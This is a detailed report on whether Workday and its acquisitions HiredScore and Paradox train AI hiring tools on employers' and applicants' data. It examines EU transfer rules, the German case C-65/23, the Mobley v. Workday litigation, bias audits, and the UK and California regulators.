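Standard contractual clauses are model terms drafted by the European Commission for contracts between senders and recipients of data. The current set dates from 2021. The clauses limit a processor to the purposes listed in an annex and give individuals the right to enforce most of the terms. They also prevail over conflicting terms in related agreements, so Workday could not use clause 10.1 to cancel those rights. An employer can check the annex to see whether it lists model training as a purpose.

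The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets European organisations send data to certified American companies without additional clauses. The European Commission decided in July 2023 that companies which certify to the framework's principles protect data adequately. Workday's *Data Privacy Framework Notice* (2026) confirms that the company and six subsidiaries have certified. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against them if they break the principles. Individuals can complain free of charge to TRUSTe, an American dispute-resolution company, and in some cases go on to binding arbitration.

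When handling complaints, Workday classes all data it processes for customers as "Non-HR", even though much of it is personnel data. It therefore directs a customer's employees to TRUSTe, whereas for data from its own employment relationships it promises to follow the advice of a panel of European regulators. When European regulators reviewed Privacy Shield, the framework's predecessor, they objected to this narrow use of "HR data" and argued that the term should cover employees' data sent to an outside service provider.

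Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court had judged the framework by the facts of 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The Commission had partly relied on the work of this US watchdog. The framework remains valid unless the Court of Justice annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. The Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, so Workday has good reason to keep the other tools.

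Companies that transfer data under standard clauses or binding corporate rules must also carry out a transfer impact assessment, which is an analysis of whether the destination country's law, particularly on government surveillance, would undermine the protection these tools are meant to provide. Companies that rely on the framework do not need one. Workday offers customers a white paper to help with the assessment, but each employer remains responsible for its own conclusion.

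The transfer rules concern where the data goes and who may see it there. Under Article 44 of the GDPR, a transfer must also comply with the rest of the regulation, so an employer could send payroll records to Workday in the US under a valid transfer tool and still have no legal basis for training a model on them. Training in a data centre in Dublin would avoid the transfer rules but would still need a legal basis.

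The EU Cloud Code of Conduct does not authorise transfers either, although customers may mistake it for a transfer tool. The Belgian regulator approved it in 2021 for cloud companies acting as processors, and Workday has declared that it follows the code. Adherence, which an independent body monitors, is evidence that a provider meets its duties as a processor, but it can't establish that pooled training falls within a processor's role. Workday's list of compliance documents includes a "Code of Conduct" without specifying which one. It might mean the company's code for its own employees, which clause 10.9 of the European agreement refers to.

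### A German employer's test of Workday

A German dispute shows how courts apply these rules to an employer that uses Workday. In 2017 a company planned to adopt Workday as the personnel system for its whole group. To test the software, it copied real staff data from its existing system to its parent company in the United States. An agreement with the works council, the staff's elected representatives, allowed it to send some data, such as names, starting dates, places of work and business contact details. The company also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, social security numbers and tax numbers.

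The chair of the works council sued for €3,000. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU Court of Justice how far a works agreement could itself justify using staff data. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 (case C-65/23) that such an agreement must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement that the processing be necessary. National courts must be able to review compliance fully, even though the employer and the works council know the workplace better.

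On 8 May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for the loss of control over his data (case 8 AZR 209/21). It held that the company had broken the GDPR by sending more data than the agreement allowed, because the test did not require the extra data. The employee had stopped contesting the transfer of the data the agreement covered, so the court did not decide whether the agreement itself met the GDPR's standard.

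Both courts examined the employer's conduct in a software test. Workday was not the defendant, and neither court considered whether Workday may train models on customers' data. The case is still relevant to customers that contribute data, because an employer that supplies more fields than a purpose requires runs a similar risk. The €200 award was small, but an employer that made the same mistake with 10,000 employees could owe €2 million if each sued and won the same amount.

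## Whether applicants' data trains recruiting models

Applicants have no say in data contribution. For the nurse who applied to the hospital in Dublin, the hospital decides.

When someone applies for a job at Workday itself, Workday is both the prospective employer and the data controller. Workday tells these applicants in its *Recruitment Privacy Statement* (2026) that it may use their data to train the AI models in its products. In its example, recruiters tend to advance sales candidates who have negotiation experience, and future models may learn from this pattern to give that experience more weight. Workday's customers could then use those models in their own hiring.

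A model can learn which candidates recruiters prefer only from real hiring decisions, so its training data has to include both what candidates wrote and whom recruiters advanced. People Workday rejected could therefore affect how its software assesses applicants elsewhere. Workday relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on this data, which applicants in Europe can object to. The company says it may de-identify or aggregate the data and does not share identifiable applications with other businesses for their own recruitment.

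The statement permits such training but does not show that Workday has done any. It also excludes people who apply for jobs with Workday's customers. The evidence about those applicants varies by product.

### Features that Workday built

Workday's administrator guide groups three features under machine learning for recruiting. One suggests jobs to external candidates, another suggests skills to them, and the third suggests skills for an employer to put in a requisition. For all three, Workday lists a single category of contributed data, Job Requisition Data. A requisition would describe the job and the skills it needs, and would contain little or no information about applicants. The software presumably needs some information about a candidate to suggest a job, but on this evidence, employers that contribute data for these features supply job descriptions rather than applications.

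The name of a category does not show every field in it. Customers can look up the fields in a report called Innovation Service Data Details, but applicants cannot run that report.

The guide's list also leaves out Candidate Skills Match, a Workday tool that compares an applicant's CV with a job posting. The tool may learn from job descriptions, Skills Cloud or past applications, but the list does not show which.

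An applicant who gets the job may contribute more data than one who doesn't. The employer is likely to keep a new hire's work history and skills in their worker or talent profile, and Workday lists both profiles as contributed data for its skills features.

### HiredScore and Paradox

Workday bought HiredScore, a maker of recruiting software, in 2024. HiredScore's Spotlight tool grades applications from A to D by how well they match the job, and its Fetch tool looks for suitable candidates among people who have applied for other jobs at the same company.

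The best public evidence that applicants' data has trained one of these products is Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore*, a datasheet with a file code from December 2024. In it, Workday says it removes any machine learning, "such as from recruiter's past decisions", that it finds creates or worsens bias. Workday also describes balancing the positive and negative examples of "considered candidates" from each demographic group.

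Suppose an employer's recruiters advanced 40 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. A model trained on those decisions could learn to mark down anything that appears more often on women's CVs. To balance the examples, a developer could leave out 50 of the 80 rejected women, so that 40% of the remaining women had advanced, the same share as the men. Workday does not describe its own method, but any version of this needs data on past candidates, the decisions about them and the group each belongs to. According to the datasheet, HiredScore used gender and race only to balance the training set and to test the results.

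Workday revised the datasheet in March 2026. *Responsible AI with HiredScore* keeps the passage on balanced learning sets but drops the references to recruiters' past decisions and to using gender and race for balancing. Workday may have changed the product or only its description. A developer can't balance examples "for each group" without knowing which group each person belongs to, so Workday probably still uses demographic data to prepare the training set. That would be compatible with its assurance that such data never enters the grading system.

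Neither datasheet identifies the employers whose candidates supplied the examples, or states whether HiredScore trains one model on customers' pooled data or a separate model for each customer. For an audit from February 2024, HiredScore supplied a random sample of applicants' data from 10 large customers. The company could therefore combine data from several employers to test its software, but this doesn't establish that it did so for training.

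HiredScore calls its grading a "smart mirror" that reflects the employer's own requirements, and says each grade is independent of the other applicants. A model that grades new applications this way could still have been trained on thousands of earlier ones.

Workday also states in both datasheets that HiredScore processes "only consented candidate data, submitted for these purposes", but does not explain whether the purposes include training. For Fetch, HiredScore describes the consent as agreement to be considered for jobs at the company, and a person could easily agree to that without expecting their data to help train a model.

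HiredScore also keeps its own copy of applicants' data. In its July 2026 product guide, Workday (2026) says that HiredScore does not automatically follow the deletion rules an employer has set in Workday. The employer has to choose one of four HiredScore policies and a retention period for each country. When the period ends, HiredScore may delete the candidate's data from its database and application, depending on the policy.

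The guide includes one example of the AI learning from people's responses, but it involves employees rather than applicants. HiredScore's career guide feature recommends internal jobs, and employees who turn one down can give a reason. Workday says these reasons help the AI make more accurate recommendations in future, which might mean recommendations for that employee or for everyone. Recruiters can also change an applicant's grade and explain why. Their explanations would make useful training data, but the guide describes them only as appearing beside the grade.

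Employers that want to know more can check the HiredScore Addendum, which Workday lists separately from the Innovation Services Addendum in its index of contract terms, and the product's AI Fact Sheet, which customers can request. They may also want to ask whether the boxes on the contribution screen apply to HiredScore, because Workday's reference page on data contributions does not cover it.

There is less public evidence about Paradox, which Workday bought in 2025. Its chatbot answers applicants' questions, screens them and schedules interviews, often for hourly jobs in shops and restaurants. The reference page does not cover it either, and the index has no addendum under its name, though other terms may apply. Applicants may tell a chatbot things they would leave off a CV, such as why they can't work nights, so it matters more for privacy whether Paradox trains on these conversations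 than whether Workday trains on job descriptions.

### Maria Rocha's petition

Maria Rocha makes several claims in the August 2025 update to her petition, and the evidence for them is uneven. She first lists the people and data covered by Workday's data-processing terms, including applicants, employees and beneficiaries, and data on ethnicity, health, pay, passports, military service and union membership. Much of this is consistent with Workday's binding corporate rules, in which Workday also mentions customers' prospective employees and employees' dependents.

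She then claims that companies use this data to build hiring tools. The list can't show that, because Workday would store a passport number for an employer checking someone's right to work whether or not any model was trained on it. The terms for Innovation Services don't show it either, since Workday describes each service in a separate document on its Community site, according to the clause in Law Insider's *Innovation Services*. For the three recruiting features in the administrator guide, the data is job requisitions. The 2024 HiredScore datasheet partly supports her claim, because it describes training examples drawn from candidates and the use of race in preparing them. No public document appears to show that health data, passports or union membership were used to train a hiring model, but Workday publishes so little about training data that this doesn't prove none were.

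Rocha is right that applicants have no opt-out, but her claim that they probably never saw a consent screen conflicts with HiredScore's assurance about consented data. Whether applicants saw one may depend on each employer's application form.

Her last claim is that the software scores people and often excludes them before a human looks at their applications. HiredScore does grade applicants, but Workday says it does not automate employment decisions. Both accounts can be true. Workday says in its recruitment privacy statement that when it receives very large numbers of applications, its own recruiters can't review every one during the first sift. If they start with applicants graded A and fill the job before reaching those graded D, the D applications go unread even though the software hasn't automatically rejected them. This is a serious concern, but it is about using a model, and it would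 remain even if Workday had never trained one on an application.

Workday does not appear to have replied publicly to the petition.

### Training data in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in California in 2023. He says employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday. His case is mainly about discrimination, but it also concerns training data. According to the court's summary in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he alleges that Workday designed its tools in a way that reflects employers' biases and relies on biased training data.

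The allegation is plausible, but that isn't evidence that it happened, and the court has made no finding on how Workday trained its tools. Workday's example of sales recruiters shows the same mechanism with a harmless preference. If recruiters had instead favoured recent graduates, a model trained on their decisions could learn to rank recent graduates higher, even if it wasn't given applicants' ages.

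In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley only had to meet a "low bar" at this stage. The order gives little detail about individual models. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by a law firm that represents employers, points out that the court mostly referred to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

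The parties soon disagreed about which tools that phrase covered. Workday wanted to leave out applicants assessed by HiredScore, arguing that HiredScore was a separate product it had bought after Mobley sued. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the group included those applicants, and told Workday to identify the customers that had switched on HiredScore's features. Her ruling determined who could join the case, but did not decide whether HiredScore and Workday's older tools shared any training data.

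Workday addressed that point in November 2026, when it asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the filings, Workday said that two different companies had built Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch and had trained them on different data. If so, a flaw in one tool's training data would not necessarily affect the others, which helps Workday argue that the applicants have too little in common to sue together. Applicants still cannot tell from Workday's statement whether any of the data came from people like them.

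Workday also argues that it makes none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments, which Judge Lin is due to hear on 9 March 2027.

### Why testing for bias needs more data

Collecting less data about applicants helps protect their privacy, but auditors need to know applicants' sex and race to check whether a tool treats men and women, or racial groups, differently.

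HiredScore's 2024 audit used a common American test, the four-fifths rule. Auditors divide each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If 50% of men and 35% of women receive a good grade, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the tool needs a closer look. The audit found no evidence of such a disparity. The published results exclude Native Americans and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, because each group made up less than 0.2% of the sample.

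A later audit had to leave out applicants who had not given their gender or race. At Workday's request, the consultancy Secretariat examined Spotlight's grades for applicants to Workday in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact in the five job profiles with the most applications. If the excluded applicants differ from the others, the audit could miss a problem that affects them.

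The gap is larger for age. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits to cover sex and race or ethnicity, but not age, which is the basis of the group claim in Mobley. Bot Mutiny reports that the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday contains no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. Workday uses the lack of an age analysis in its defence. Withholding applicants' ages may protect them from a biased recruiter, but it also makes age bias in the software harder to prove.

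Workday may be able to test its own hiring for age bias. Its privacy statement lists age among the information it may use to monitor equal opportunities, where local law allows.

The usual compromise is to keep demographic data apart from the model and use it only for testing and for balancing the training set, as HiredScore described in 2024. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, similarly lets providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect this sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This reduces the conflict, but somebody still has to ask applicants for the information, and applicants have to trust that nobody will use it against them.

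### Regulators in Britain and California

In November 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, which examined some of these practices. The ICO did not name the companies, so readers cannot tell from the report whether Workday or HiredScore was among them.

The ICO found that some providers had collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build large databases of potential candidates without the candidates' knowledge. Some tools guessed people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from their names. The ICO said such guesses are not accurate enough for monitoring bias, so they can't replace the missing answers when applicants don't provide this information.

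It also found that some providers had wrongly described themselves as processors. Under its guidance, a provider that uses one recruiter's candidate data to develop a central AI model, and then supplies the model to other recruiters, is a controller for that work. If HiredScore trains a model this way, Workday would struggle to argue in Britain that it is only a processor.

The companies accepted all or part of nearly 300 recommendations. In June 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment a priority in its AI strategy, but it does not appear to have announced any action against Workday over training data.

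California's privacy law has fully covered job applicants since 2023, and it treats training more leniently. Under rules in force since January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses personal information to train software for significant decisions, including hiring. If the training began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment, which it does not have to publish. An earlier draft would have let people opt out of having their data used for such training, but the state's privacy agency removed that right before adopting the rules. The notices and opt-outs that begin in January 2027 apply to the use of automated systems to make decisions about people.

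Another California rule lets a service provider use a client's data to build or improve its own services, but not to perform services for somebody else. The regulations give the example of an email marketing company, which may study how people respond to one client's emails and use the results to improve its service for every client, but may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's emails. By analogy, Workday could probably use one employer's applications to improve a grading model for all its customers, but could not pass the applicants on to another employer's recruiters.

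The state's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to preserve data from automated hiring systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need those records, even if she would have preferred the employer to delete her application as soon as it rejected her.
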